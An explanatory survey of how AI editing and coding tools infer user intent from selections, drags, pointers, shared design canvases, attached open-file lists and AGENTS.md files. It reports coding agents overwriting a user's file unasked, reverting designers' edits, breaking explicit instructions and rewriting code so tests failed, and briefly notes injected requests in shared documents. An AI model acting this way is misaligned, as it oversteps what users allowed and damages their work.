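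Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the menus also taught people how to write prompts. People who had already used cartokit often used its terms when writing to Copilot, naming a type of map, a property and a method for grouping the data. Of the four near-beginners who finished with Copilot, three had used a version of cartokit first. This is weak evidence, because Copilot came first in only a third of the orders, so about two thirds of the participants had used cartokit before it anyway.

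### What a selection adds to a prompt

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Augmented Instruction*, propose a general model of tools that combine prompts with clicks, drags and selections. It has six parts: the person, the text prompt, the interaction (such as a click), the artifact (the document, image or code in question), the AI model and the "augmented instruction". In the simplest case, they fit together as follows:

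1. The person types a prompt and selects part of the artifact.
2. The software combines the prompt and the selection into an augmented instruction.
3. The AI model receives the augmented instruction and changes the artifact.

The AI model receives only the software's record of a click, so tools that look alike to the user can behave differently, as the two gestures in DirectGPT do.

If a picture contains several flowers and the user types "make the flower brighter", the words don't identify which flower to change. Clicking one adds that information to the instruction. *Prompting Generative AI with Interaction-Augmented Instructions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 tools and found that 29 used interactions, such as clicking, to restrict what the AI model acts on.

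Selecting an object helps much less when it is unclear which operation the user wants. In another example from *Interaction-Augmented Instruction*, a team of AI agents has produced a video about stock prices, with an animated line for each company and a spoken commentary. The user types "Emphasize Amazon's data". One agent could animate Amazon's line, or another could add more about Amazon to the commentary. Clicking the line would not help, because the words already identify Amazon. *Interaction-Augmented Instruction* proposes that the AI model list the possible actions and let the user confirm the right ones before anything changes, much as IntenBot does with its list of instructions for a household robot.

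Selecting something can also leave the scope of a request unclear, because people select things either to refer to them or to limit a change to them. A designer who selects one heading and types "use this font for headings" is referring to it. If the designer types "use a lighter font" instead, they probably want to change only that heading, but they could want all the headings to match. DirectGPT avoids this problem by giving each meaning its own gesture. Users drop an object into the prompt to refer to it, and select an object to limit the change to it. In a tool with only one gesture, the AI model has to work out the meaning from the words.

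Some gestures can convey an operation as well. *Texterial* (Shen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) treats text like clay, so a writer can stretch a passage to expand it or smooth it with a finger. Ten people who tried this and a related design in focus groups found the gestures intuitive. But stretching a paragraph shows only that it should be longer. The writer may want another example or a fuller explanation, and would have to say which.

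### One drag, several edits

In most drawing programs, dragging the corner of a box resizes it and dragging the middle moves it. The drag is unambiguous because each part of the box has a set function, but a photograph has no such handles. In drag-based image editing, the user marks a point in a picture and where it should end up, and an AI model redraws the picture to match.

A drag often leaves the user's intention unclear. *DragNeXt* (2025) gives the example of a drag that starts on a nose, which could mean moving the nose or the whole head. *Inpaint4Drag* (2025) shows a polar bear image where a single drag has at least five possible meanings: moving the body, bending the forearm, raising the paw, stretching the upper body or shifting the entire scene.

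Even when it is clear which object the user means, one drag cannot fully specify how to move, rotate and resize it. A drag supplies only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distances the point travels. The software needs four: two for the movement, one for the angle and one for the size.

Take a box with its centre at (0, 0) and a corner at (30, 40):

- If the user drags the corner to (60, 80), the box may have moved 30 units across and 40 up, or it may have doubled in size around its centre.
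- If the user drags the corner to (−40, 30), the box may have moved 70 units to the left and 10 down, or it may have turned a quarter of the way round.

A second drag on another point supplies the two missing numbers, unless the user wants to bend or stretch the object. It also doesn't help if the software has selected the nose when the user meant the head.

Designers have tried several ways to settle what a drag means. *TDEdit* (2025) uses a fixed rule in which the first drag moves the whole object and any later ones reshape it. Users who know the rule can predict the result, but someone who only wants to reshape an object may be surprised when it moves. *Inpaint4Drag* instead has the user mark the region that should change, which is more work but makes clear whether the drag applies to, for example, a bear's paw or the whole bear.

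The software can also guess from the picture which edit the user had in mind. *Drag as Evidence* (2026) includes instructions for doing this. If the drag starts on a small feature, the software should first consider whether the user wants to change the larger structure it belongs to. The distance of the drag then indicates how large the change should be. The instructions also rule out adding or removing objects, since a drag is an unlikely way to ask for either.

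The remaining option is to combine drags with a text prompt, as *CLIPDrag* (2024) does. Earlier systems that used only drags tended to move or reshape things even when the user wanted a different kind of change, such as a new facial expression. With a prompt, the user can name the kind of change and use the drag to show where it should happen.

*ThinkDrag* (October 2026) normally infers the edit from the picture and the drag, but it also accepts a text description, because 10% of its training examples included one. In the published examples, the same drag on a flower either widens the flower or opens its petals, depending on the text. Another drag makes a candle thicker or its flame longer. These examples show that a few words can settle what a drag means, but not how often people need to add them.

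In Bolt's system, the user named the operation and pointed to show where, which was enough because the shapes had no parts. A drag on a photograph shows the position and extent of a change precisely, but it may leave unclear which operation the user wants and which part it applies to. A user who drags a petal outwards and types "open the flower" makes all four clear.

### A pointer that waits for the user

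In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced an experimental mouse pointer based on its Gemini model. *Reimagining the mouse pointer for the AI era* (Baranes and Marchant, 2026) explains that the software captures what is around the cursor, so a user can point at something and say "fix this" or "move that here". For example, a user can point at a picture of a building and ask for directions, or point at a table of figures and ask for a pie chart. The post also announced that users of Gemini in the Chrome browser could point at part of a web page and ask about it, and that a feature called Magic Pointer would follow on Googlebook laptops.

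The idea is close to Put-That-There, but the software has a harder task. Bolt's system had drawn every shape on the screen, so it could identify a shape by its position alone. Gemini has to recognise what is on the screen, and several things may lie under the cursor. A user who points at a word may mean the word, the sentence or the whole paragraph. According to Baranes and Marchant, pointing is enough for the AI to work out which piece of text, image or code the request concerns.

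Magic Pointer lets the user check part of this before Gemini acts. Alexander Kuscher, a product director at Google, explains in *Here's what Magic Pointer processes on your Googlebook* (Keverenge, 2026) that the feature does nothing until the user deliberately activates it. The laptop then identifies and highlights the things on the screen that the user can select, such as an email or an image. An item's content goes to a model in Google's cloud only when the user selects it and asks for something.

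Deliberate activation protects privacy and helps the software tell which cursor movements are meant as signals. Kuscher mentioned an internal test in which some employees moved their cursors about a mile in a working day. Very little of that movement can have been meant to communicate anything, since people also move the cursor while they read or push it out of the way.

If the user has to activate the pointer before asking for help, the software does not have to infer from a resting cursor that help is wanted. Suppose a user's cursor comes to rest 500 times a day, and on 10 of those occasions the user wants help with what is under it. If software without an activation step recognises all 10 requests but mistakes 2% of the other 490 pauses for requests, it will produce about 10 false alarms, so about half of its responses will be unrequested.

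Activating Magic Pointer also lets the user know when pointing counts as part of a request. Unlike someone whose editor attaches open files automatically, a user who has just switched it on and sees an email highlighted knows that the software has registered that email, and can pick something else if it's the wrong one. The highlight doesn't show what Gemini will do with the email, though, and "fix this" could mean correcting the spelling, changing the tone or checking the facts.

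The Google DeepMind post describes principles, demonstrations and products, but it reports no user study and no measure of how often Gemini misunderstands users. It would be useful to measure separately how often the pointer picks out the thing the user means and how often Gemini then does what the user wants with it. A better pointer could improve the first rate considerably and leave the second almost unchanged.

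## Designers and an agent editing the same canvas

Switching on Google's pointer tells the software to treat the next selection as part of a request. A designer who edits a page while an agent is working on it gives no such signal, so the edit may be a message to the agent, or the designer may just be working on another part of the job. The agent also has to work out which changes the designer made, because its own changes appear on the same canvas.

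Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, used two experimental agents to study designers and an agent editing the same canvas in Figma, a program in which several people can design a website together. Figma has more than 690,000 paying teams, according to The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you*. It has since added its own agent, and the company says people can work in parallel with several agents in one workspace, according to heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent*.

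### An agent that works in plain view

Ten professional designers tried the first experimental agent for about 90 minutes each. They spoke their requests and could click on things as they talked, for instance selecting part of a page while asking for colour variations of "this section". The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, used ordinary Figma operations such as drawing a frame or setting a colour. Each step appeared on the canvas as it happened, and a small character hovered over the part the agent was changing.

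Like the Lego directors who could see their builders' hands, the designers could check the work without asking about it. Five noticed partway through that the agent had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. Some prepared the next part while the agent worked. One saw the direction the agent was taking with the top of the page and began looking for reference images to match.

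Watching also made designers want to join in. Eight said that seeing the process made them more aware of how they wanted things done. One of them "wanted to just jump in and show it" instead of explaining later. But when designers edited the canvas while the agent was working, it sometimes misinterpreted or reversed their changes. The designers this happened to stopped intervening and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Six designers were already wary because they had learned from using other agents that a change made halfway through could derail the whole job.

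This small exploratory study had no text-only control and no version of the agent that hid its steps, so its results can't be used to estimate how many misunderstandings the visible steps prevented.

### Whose change was it?

After each step, the first agent compared the canvas with its state before the step and checked whether the result fulfilled the plan. The comparison could reveal that something had changed, but not who had changed it. Suppose the plan calls for a blue button:

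1. Before the step, there is no button.
2. The agent creates a blue one.
3. The designer turns it green before the agent checks the canvas.
4. The agent finds a green button where the plan calls for a blue one. It concludes that its own step went wrong and turns the button blue again.

Son and colleagues do not trace individual cases, but their explanation of the reversals predicts errors like this one.

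Their second agent, CLEO, also looks at the result that each Figma operation returns. In the example, the operation returns a blue button but the canvas contains a green one, so CLEO attributes the difference to the designer. It also attributes to the designer every change made between requests, when CLEO is idle.

CLEO then decides whether the designer's change should alter its plan. It is instructed to keep the plan unless the change clearly conflicts with the overall direction, and not to revise it for styling changes. It is also instructed not to suggest deleting or modifying the designer's work unless the designer asks. CLEO can therefore leave the green button alone without knowing why the designer made it green.

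The attribution can still fail. CLEO receives detailed information only about the outermost objects on a page, so it may have to detect changes to anything inside them by comparing pictures. Its design rules require buttons to go inside frames nested in larger frames, so a recoloured button is probably one of the harder changes to track, especially if the new shade is close to the old one.

A more reliable approach is to record changes as they happen. In *Who Asked for This?*, Xiao (2026) points out that snapshots of a text cannot always show how it changed. Correcting a misspelt word, for example, produces the same before and after snapshots as deleting it and typing the correct word. In Xiao's system, Reactant, a writer puts requests to an agent in the document, and the system saves each request with the edit that followed. It labels all other changes "unbound" without guessing their source.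 If someone alters the file while the agent is working on it, Reactant rejects the agent's version to avoid overwriting the new work. The record shows what the writer asked for and what the agent changed, though the agent may still have misunderstood the request.

Programmers face the same problem when an agent shares their files. OpenAI (2025) instructs a coding agent to treat changes it did not make as the user's and never to revert them unless asked. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, the agent must stop and ask the user what to do.

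These instructions, like CLEO's, assume that the user did everything the agent did not. That assumption works with one person and one agent, but not when several people and agents are editing the same canvas. Third parties who can write to a workspace can also mislead an agent about what the user wants, for example by leaving a request in a shared document that the agent carries out as if it were the user's own.

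An agent can also make the opposite mistake and attribute software's work to the user. *Souffleur* (2026), which describes a phone display for conversations with a voice agent, includes an extreme case in which one person performed none of the 75 operations that produced her workspace. Automatic extraction performed 68 and the agent performed 7. She also left all six of the agent's drafts of her song list unedited.

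Even a change the user requested may include details they did not choose. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, one participant had asked for changes to a person in a picture but considered the result collaborative because the AI had chosen details such as the hair length and the pattern of the clothes. Similarly, if a designer asks for a green button and the agent picks the shade, the result is evidence that the designer wants green, but not that they like that shade.

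### Working alongside CLEO

Son and colleagues then observed 12 designers using CLEO. On the first day, the designers filled in an empty section of a web page to match the rest, and designed another page from scratch. While CLEO worked, they could edit anything, speak to it again or press a button to stop it. On the second day, they reviewed recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing.

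The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns. Each turn lasted from when CLEO began a task until it finished or the designer stopped it. The table shows how often each kind of action occurred. The percentages add up to more than 100 because designers often took more than one kind of action in a turn.

| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.20% |
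| Left CLEO to it and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked on the canvas alongside CLEO | 33.73% |
| Gave another spoken instruction | 26.67% |
| Stopped CLEO | 7.06% |

An earlier version of the paper, with 10 designers and 214 turns, gives similar figures.

Designers who were new to CLEO, or had given it an unfamiliar kind of task, often watched it from start to finish to learn what it could do, even when they saw a reason to step in. Once they knew what to expect, they moved between their own work and CLEO's, checking on it when they had attention to spare.

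Designers worked alongside CLEO in five ways. They edited its work to show it what they wanted, worked on the same part of the page at the same time, or completed a part it had not reached yet. They also copied pieces of its unfinished work for their own use, or duplicated the whole thing and edited the copy elsewhere.

Designers started doing these things when something CLEO had made gave them an idea, when they wanted to see or use a result sooner, or when the design was ready for fine adjustments. If CLEO misread a request or its work got worse, they might instead give it a new instruction or stop it. Whether they edited or spoke depended partly on which was easier. Three designers who wanted slightly more space between navigation buttons moved the buttons themselves. Designers found it easier to talk when they wanted, for example, something redesigned to follow a reference.

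Designers who could show CLEO what they wanted by editing the canvas still often gave it spoken instructions. Of the 86 turns in which they worked alongside CLEO, 45 also contained another spoken instruction. It is unclear from the published counts whether the instructions and the edits concerned the same thing.

Son and colleagues suggest that an agent should interpret each form of joint work differently. If a designer makes a small adjustment to spacing or a shadow, the agent should work that way from now on. If the designer copies a piece of the agent's work, the agent should take that as approval to carry on. If the designer edits a duplicate, that is separate work, and the agent should not change its behaviour. However, they acknowledge that CLEO treats all of these as the same signal. They built it to distinguish feedback from independent work, but it does so only roughly, by checking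 whether an edit conflicts with its plan.

In 10.59% of turns, designers still found that CLEO had interpreted a request in a way they did not intend, or that the request had been too vague. The researchers did not count how often CLEO misinterpreted edits, or compare it with their first agent or a text-only agent on the same tasks. This second exploratory study had 12 designers and no such comparison, so it is better evidence of how people work alongside an agent than of whether CLEO understood them better than the other agents would have.

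### One recoloured button

Suppose CLEO is building a page that will have a dozen blue buttons, and the designer turns the first one green. Even if CLEO correctly attributes the change to the designer, the change could mean at least four things.

| Reading | What the agent should do | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A correction to this button | Leave it green and keep the others blue | The button has a special role, such as confirming a purchase |
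| An example to copy everywhere | Make the other buttons green | The designer says "like this", or green is the client's main colour |
| A private experiment | Leave it alone and draw no conclusion | The designer is working on a copy, or tries several colours in a row |
| A slip | Leave it for the designer to undo, or mention it | The designer was changing something next to it, or green appears nowhere else |

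An agent sharing a canvas with a designer has difficulty telling whether an edit is meant to show it what to do, is simply part of the designer's own work, or is an accident. In Son and colleagues' illustration of CLEO, a designer turns a title blue and the agent then adds blue decorative lines elsewhere. This helps if the designer meant blue to be the page's new colour, but if they were only trying it out, the change now takes longer to undo.

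Often the agent can wait, working on the text and images first and leaving the remaining buttons until last. By then the designer may have undone the change, which suggests a slip or an experiment, or turned a second button green, which makes a slip unlikely. But a second green button doesn't necessarily mean the agent should do the rest, since the designer may be happy to recolour them by hand.

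Cursor position may help an agent judge when to pause. Three designers told Son and colleagues that when they centred their view on the agent's work and moved the cursor towards it, they were usually about to step in. The researchers propose that an agent should pause when it detects this, but they did not test the idea. Pausing would help the agent avoid conflicting with the designer's edit more than it would help the agent understand that edit.

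If the agent has to decide now, it can compare the cost of asking with the cost of guessing wrong. Let *e* be the probability that the designer wants all the buttons green, and suppose that:

- if the agent wrongly leaves the others blue, the designer spends 10 seconds asking for the change
- if it wrongly turns them green, the designer spends 40 seconds noticing and restoring them
- answering a question takes 5 seconds

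The expected time lost is 10*e* seconds if the agent leaves the other buttons blue, 40(1 − *e*) seconds if it turns them green, and 5 seconds if it asks. Asking loses the least time when *e* is between 0.5 and 0.875. Below that range, the agent should leave the other buttons blue, and above it, the agent should turn them green.

The range depends heavily on how hard mistakes are to repair. If the agent says it has changed the other buttons and offers a one-click undo, restoring them may also take only 10 seconds. Asking then never saves time over the better guess. If instead the agent is about to build 20 more pages in the old colour, wrongly keeping blue might waste 100 seconds, and asking becomes worthwhile as soon as *e* exceeds 0.05. These estimates assume that the designer notices the mistake. An unnoticed one could do far more harm, so the agent has another reason to ask before changing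 parts of the page that the designer cannot see.

### Commenting on a plan or editing it

Son and colleagues let designers use both words and edits, but did not measure which of the two produced the changes the designers wanted. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate both, using plans instead of web pages. Each plan is a diagram in which boxes represent subtasks and arrows show which results each subtask needs. Each subtask goes to one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense.

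Thirteen people from an industrial research lab corrected flawed plans for answering eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. They could edit the plan's diagram themselves or type comments that GPT-4o used to rewrite the plan. Everyone used a basic system for half of the questions and an extended one, AMBIPOM, for the other half. AMBIPOM also let people comment on a selected part of the plan and had tools for merging and splitting subtasks, some of which used the language model.

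| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Comments | Direct edits |
|---|---|---|
| Changes matched what I intended (basic system) | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Changes matched what I intended (AMBIPOM) | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Required a lot of mental effort (basic system) | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Required a lot of mental effort (AMBIPOM) | 3.2 | 3.9 |

With both systems, people felt that direct edits came closer to what they intended but took more effort. One person compared commenting on a whole plan to "rolling a dice" and worried that the model would ruin parts that already worked.

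The differences are modest, and He and colleagues did not test whether they could be due to chance. People tended to edit by hand for small changes they already had in mind and to write comments for larger ones, so edits may have matched their intent better partly because the changes were simpler. Both systems offered both methods, so this study had no text-only control either. People got 63.5% of the final answers right with AMBIPOM, which gave them more ways to steer the plan, and 71.2% with the basic system.

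One reason may be that commenting on a selected part of a plan can lead to worse repairs. He and colleagues tested this separately, without participants, by giving the model deliberately damaged plans and comments describing the repairs. When the model could change only the selected part, the rest of the plan stayed intact. But on the mathematics problems, the repaired plans produced the right answer 54.5% of the time, compared with 84% when the model rewrote the whole plan.

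Unlike DirectGPT, AMBIPOM gave its model only the selected subtasks and a specification of their required inputs and outputs. Showing the model the rest of the plan raised accuracy to 65.7%, still well below the accuracy of rewriting the whole plan. Editing only a selection may work less well for plans than for paragraphs, because a change to one subtask can require changes to others outside the selection. Compared with rewriting the whole plan, working on the selection alone did slightly better at rewording a single subtask (90% against 86%) but much worse at adding a missing one (13% against 86%).

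## A code editor that tells the agent which files are open

An agent on a shared canvas can see that the designer has changed something, and an agent in a code editor may also learn what the user has only looked at. The editor Cursor, now called Grok Build, gives its agent a list of the files the user has open or recently viewed.

Cursor attaches a list of recently viewed files to the first message of every chat, and two 2026 threads on its forum show how this can go wrong. In April, a user called A_K2 asked in *Recently Viewed Files Injected into Chats* how to turn the list off. A later bug report, *Agent receives unrelated “focused file / recently viewed” context without chat isolation*, concerns a file that was on the screen while the user was asking about something else. Staff replied that the list contains file paths (names and locations) but not the files' contents, and that the model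 also gets a note that the files may not be relevant.

People normally open a file for their own work, not to tell the agent something, but knowing which files are open often helps the agent because people tend to ask about what they are reading.

### Three reported failures

The programmer who filed the bug report was using a chat to investigate one customer's case and had opened a file from a different case in the editor. When they asked the agent which problems the customer had run into and which of those already had conclusions, its answer included the other case, which they had never mentioned in the chat. The conversation made it clear which customer they meant, but there was still an ambiguity of relevance, because the agent had to judge whether the open file had anything to do with the question.

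A_K2 had a plan open and told a new chat to edit it, but the agent began editing a README, a file that introduces a project, which A_K2 had already closed. Asked why, the agent replied that no files were open and that the README was the only recently viewed file it could see. If that was accurate, the list of files available to the agent left out the open plan. In a later post, a user with a single plan open typed "implement this plan". That agent had information about the open plan but chose a closed one from the previous chat.

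The third failure was potentially the most harmful. A user wanted a new file, but the agent, running on Google's Gemini, overwrote a closed file whose name seemed to fit the request. It said it had seen the name on the list and assumed the user wanted to replace that file. The ambiguity here is between creating a file and replacing one.

Other posts in the thread describe the agent using material the user hadn't asked it to use. One user asked for a review of version 2 of a document, and the agent used version 1 as well. Another had dealt with about 65 problems on a website and opened a new chat for six more, but the agent found the old list and began making changes based on that too. A file path alone can cause such mistakes because the agent can use it to open the file.

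These reports show that the failure exists, but not how common it is. People post on a forum when something has gone wrong, and nobody counted the chats in which the list helped or made no difference. Some of the evidence about causes comes from asking the agent why it did something, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong. A_K2 had deleted the chat about the README, so Cursor's staff could not check it. The best confirmation comes from Cursor, which accepted in its reply to the bug report that the model can give the file on the screen too much weight.

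### Why users could not easily correct it

The chat does not show the list, so the user sees the agent working on the wrong file without an explanation. To prevent the mistake, they would have to guess that the agent had information about a file they had closed an hour earlier, and tell the agent to ignore it.

A_K2 discovered the list only because new chats kept repeating earlier chats' mistakes, which A_K2 traced to a file that all the chats had received. In another exchange, an agent said it was relying on a snapshot attached to the session, which listed recent code changes. The user had not attached anything and asked, "What snapshot?"

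Starting a new chat, a common way to clear up a misunderstanding, does not work here because Cursor attaches its list of open files again. A_K2 was opening new chats so that an agent could check earlier work independently, but the list pointed the new agent to the files the earlier one had used.

### The case for attaching the list

Cursor's staff told the programmer who filed the bug report that this was expected behaviour. Without the list, they wrote, the agent often loses track of what the user is looking at and starts touching unrelated code. Users had complained of much the same harm, so removing the list for everyone might cause more mistakes than it prevented. Even some critics called including the list a reasonable default and asked only for a way to turn it off.

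The company gave no figures, but an invented example shows how to weigh the mistakes the list prevents against those it causes. Suppose a programmer sends 100 requests, and 30 of them depend on the open file without naming it, as "fix this function" does. Without the list, the agent gets 12 of those 30 wrong. With the list, it gets 3 wrong, but the list misleads it on 5% of the other 70 requests, which adds 3.5 mistakes. The list cuts total mistakes from 12 to 6.5.

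Suppose another programmer reads unrelated files while the agent works, so that only 10 requests in 100 depend on the open file. At the same rates, the agent makes 4 mistakes without the list and 5.5 with it. The company could be right about some users and its critics about others, which is a reason to let each user choose. An agent could also reduce the 5% by giving an open file less weight, as it should with a step that may belong to another errand.

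### Workarounds and removable attachments

Cursor's staff suggested four ways to keep an unrelated file from affecting a chat.

| Suggestion | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Use a separate window for each investigation | Each window has its own list | It does not separate two plans in the same project |
| Name the relevant files with an @ sign | Files the user names outrank the list | The user has to remember to do it, and a file that does not exist yet has no path to name |
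| Close unrelated tabs | It removes the strongest hint | A closed file can stay on the list as recently viewed |
| Add a rule that the agent should ignore open files unless the user mentions them | The model may disregard the list | The model still receives the list and may not follow the rule |

All four leave users to guard against something they cannot see. In 2025, Cursor still showed the attachment as a label for the active tab in its prompt box, and users could remove the label before sending a message. But Texarkanine, in *Is there a way to disable adding `Active Tab` to every chat?* (2025), complained of having to remove it from every new message by clicking a small target that was easy to forget. Texarkanine liked to read plans for future work while the agent was busy, and once sent the agent new instructions with such a plan open. The agent started on the plan instead.

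A removable label therefore prevents a mistake only if the user checks it each time. A user who forgets can still see afterwards what went wrong, whereas A_K2 had to question the agent to find out.

Cursor later relied more on the agent to find context for itself. Its *2.0 · Changelog* announced that the company had removed many of the items users could attach by hand, because the agent no longer needed them to gather context. A user's feature request, *Restore Lost Agent Chat Options*, reports that users of the same version could no longer remove the open file from a chat.

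Anthropic's Claude Code drew a similar complaint. Its extension for the editor VS Code attached the open file automatically, and one user wrote a script that altered the extension to stop this while still letting the agent see selected text. Newer versions make the script unnecessary. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt box shows the name of the open file and the number of selected lines. The user can click an X to drop a selection, or permanently turn off either kind of attachment in the settings. With automatic attachment of the open file turned off, the agent learns about the file only if the user's message includes text selected in it. Selecting text is more deliberate than leaving a file open, but less deliberate than activating Google's pointer before using it.

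A proposal in A_K2's thread would give Cursor separate settings for recently viewed files and open files. In two of the three failures, the misleading file was closed, so turning off only recently viewed files would have kept it off the list. The agent could still have received the open file, which the company considers so useful. This change would not have helped in the customer's case, where the misleading file was on the screen.

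Dietrich described a similar problem with unwanted attachments in a third product, an assistant for JetBrains editors, in *AI Assistant sees outdated files and attaches random files*. The support team called it a known issue and suggested turning off a mode that searches the whole project.

### Predicting what a developer wants from editor activity

The users in these threads had typed a request, but some researchers want coding assistants to work out what a developer wants before the developer asks. Li, Jia and colleagues introduced a test of this, called ProCodeBench, in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (May 2026). They recorded 1,246 experienced developers working on their own projects for three days and collected about 4.63 million events, including edits, file views, text selections and terminal commands.

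The recordings were not labeled with what the developers wanted, so a language model picked out stretches of activity that seemed to serve one goal and described the goal. Two experts corrected the results. In one example, a developer writes code for retrying a failed request, then looks through files that make such requests. The correct prediction is that the developer wants to apply the new code to those files.

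Li and colleagues tested 13 methods. Seven were language models that received only the activity, four also retrieved related code from the repository (the project's files), and two were agents that could browse the repository. Another model judged whether each prediction meant the same as the description of the goal. The test set has 774 cases, but the published scores cover 759. The table shows how often a single prediction was correct.

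| Model | Activity only | With the best retrieval method | With the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.4% | 11.6% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5 | 7.8% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.8% | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.8% | – | – |

Repository context helped every model that received it, but only GPT-5.4 improved greatly, from 6.6% to 35.6%. The agents averaged 23 tool calls per prediction, which is slow for an assistant meant to step in while someone is working. Using activity alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the goal in only 24.4% of cases, even with five attempts.

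These percentages are not error rates for Cursor, whose users say what they want. A model and two experts reconstructed the "correct" goals, so a prediction could match what the developer wanted and still count as wrong. Newer models may do better. Even so, the scores suggest that editor activity without a request is poor evidence of intent.

Edits helped Claude much more than terminal commands or switches between files did. When the researchers removed edits from the recordings, Claude's score fell from 13.6% to 4.2%. Removing terminal commands lowered it to 11.9%, and removing file switches lowered it to 12.5%, a difference of eight cases out of 759. MiniMax, the weakest model, got two more cases right without the file switches. The other records also contain file names, so the test may understate the value of knowing what someone has viewed. But it gives no reason to treat a recently viewed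 file as a strong clue.

Much of what developers do has little to do with their eventual goal. In an example from Li and colleagues, a developer fixing a crash in some login code also opens a configuration file and a README and undoes an edit. The researchers mark six of the 16 steps as redundant. They chose the example to illustrate the problem and did not measure how much of developers' activity is unrelated to their goal, so it does not show what is typical.

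Artificial recordings leave out most of this. When a language model imitated the developers, it went almost straight from opening a file to editing and testing it. Further training Qwen-3-8B, a small model, on these imitations lowered its score from 2.5% to 2.0%, while training it on the real recordings raised its score to 5.8%. An assistant that works well with simulated users may therefore do much worse with people who browse and change their minds.

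### How often agents misread developers

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for misunderstandings in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. They counted a misunderstanding only if the developer objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 found and classified the episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and agreed that 93% were genuine.

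The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the 16,118 problem episodes, or about 4,300 times. That is roughly one misreading for every five sessions, though some sessions may have had several and many had none. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important. One developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages, but the agent made a single page that kept loading as the user scrolled.

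More often, in 38% of episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction. Telling the agent more about open files would not help much in those cases, because the developer had already said what they wanted.

| | Sessions in an editor | Sessions on the command line |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per 100 messages from the developer | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| Share in which the agent misread the intent | 28.4% | 24.3% |
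| Share in which the agent broke an explicit instruction | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Share caused by an incomplete or ambiguous instruction | 17.7% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives nearly four misreadings per 100 messages in editors and just over one on the command line. The study cannot establish whether the automatic attachments in editors caused this difference, or whether developers who share a screen with the agent explain less. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, and Tang and colleagues did not record what the editors had attached. People in editors may also send shorter, more frequent messages.

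There were probably more misreadings than were recorded, especially in editors, where a developer can undo a change without telling the agent. Most of the recorded problems did no harm beyond wasting developers' effort and reducing their trust. When an agent corrected a problem during a session, it was nearly always because the developer had objected.

Problems also tended to recur. After a session with at least one problem, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of having one too, compared with 34% after a session without any. This resembles A_K2's experience of old mistakes recurring in new chats, but there are other explanations, such as a difficult project that causes trouble in every session.

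### Instruction files that go out of date

Many projects also keep ambient context in an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of every session. It might explain how to run the tests or which conventions to follow. Unlike an open file, it is a deliberate message to the agent, but it stays the same until someone edits it, so it may describe code as it was months ago.

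Even an accurate instruction file may not help an agent succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from repositories whose developers had written such files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

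*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with two agents. But Khatri calculated that the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference as large as 30 points. In one project, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set less often and finished about a quarter sooner, although with only five tasks this could be chance. Such a warning is useful because an agent cannot easily learn from the code how long the tests take.

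Because agents follow these files so closely, outdated instructions can do harm. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might prescribe "print" for reporting messages when all the code used a logging system. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each added a feature to every project.

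The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the agent receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train language models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. In another 160 runs, they added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when the two disagreed and to report the conflict. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed.

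The added sentence worked so well partly because the file was always the outdated source in this experiment. But a team replacing "print" with a logging system may update the file before the code. The same sentence would then make the agent continue the old convention, though the user would at least learn about the conflict.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied outdated lines from three real projects. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, another gave the old location of some code, and the third described a procedure that used an old folder. Two Claude models fixed 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed, in 732 runs.

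| Outdated line | Runs in which the agent used the old path |
|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an old path when the task led them to it. Every fix to the first project ended with running its tests, but no task in the code-location project required the file that had moved. An outdated line therefore does more harm in some sessions than in others, just as an irrelevant open file does harm only if the agent looks for something to fill a gap in the request.

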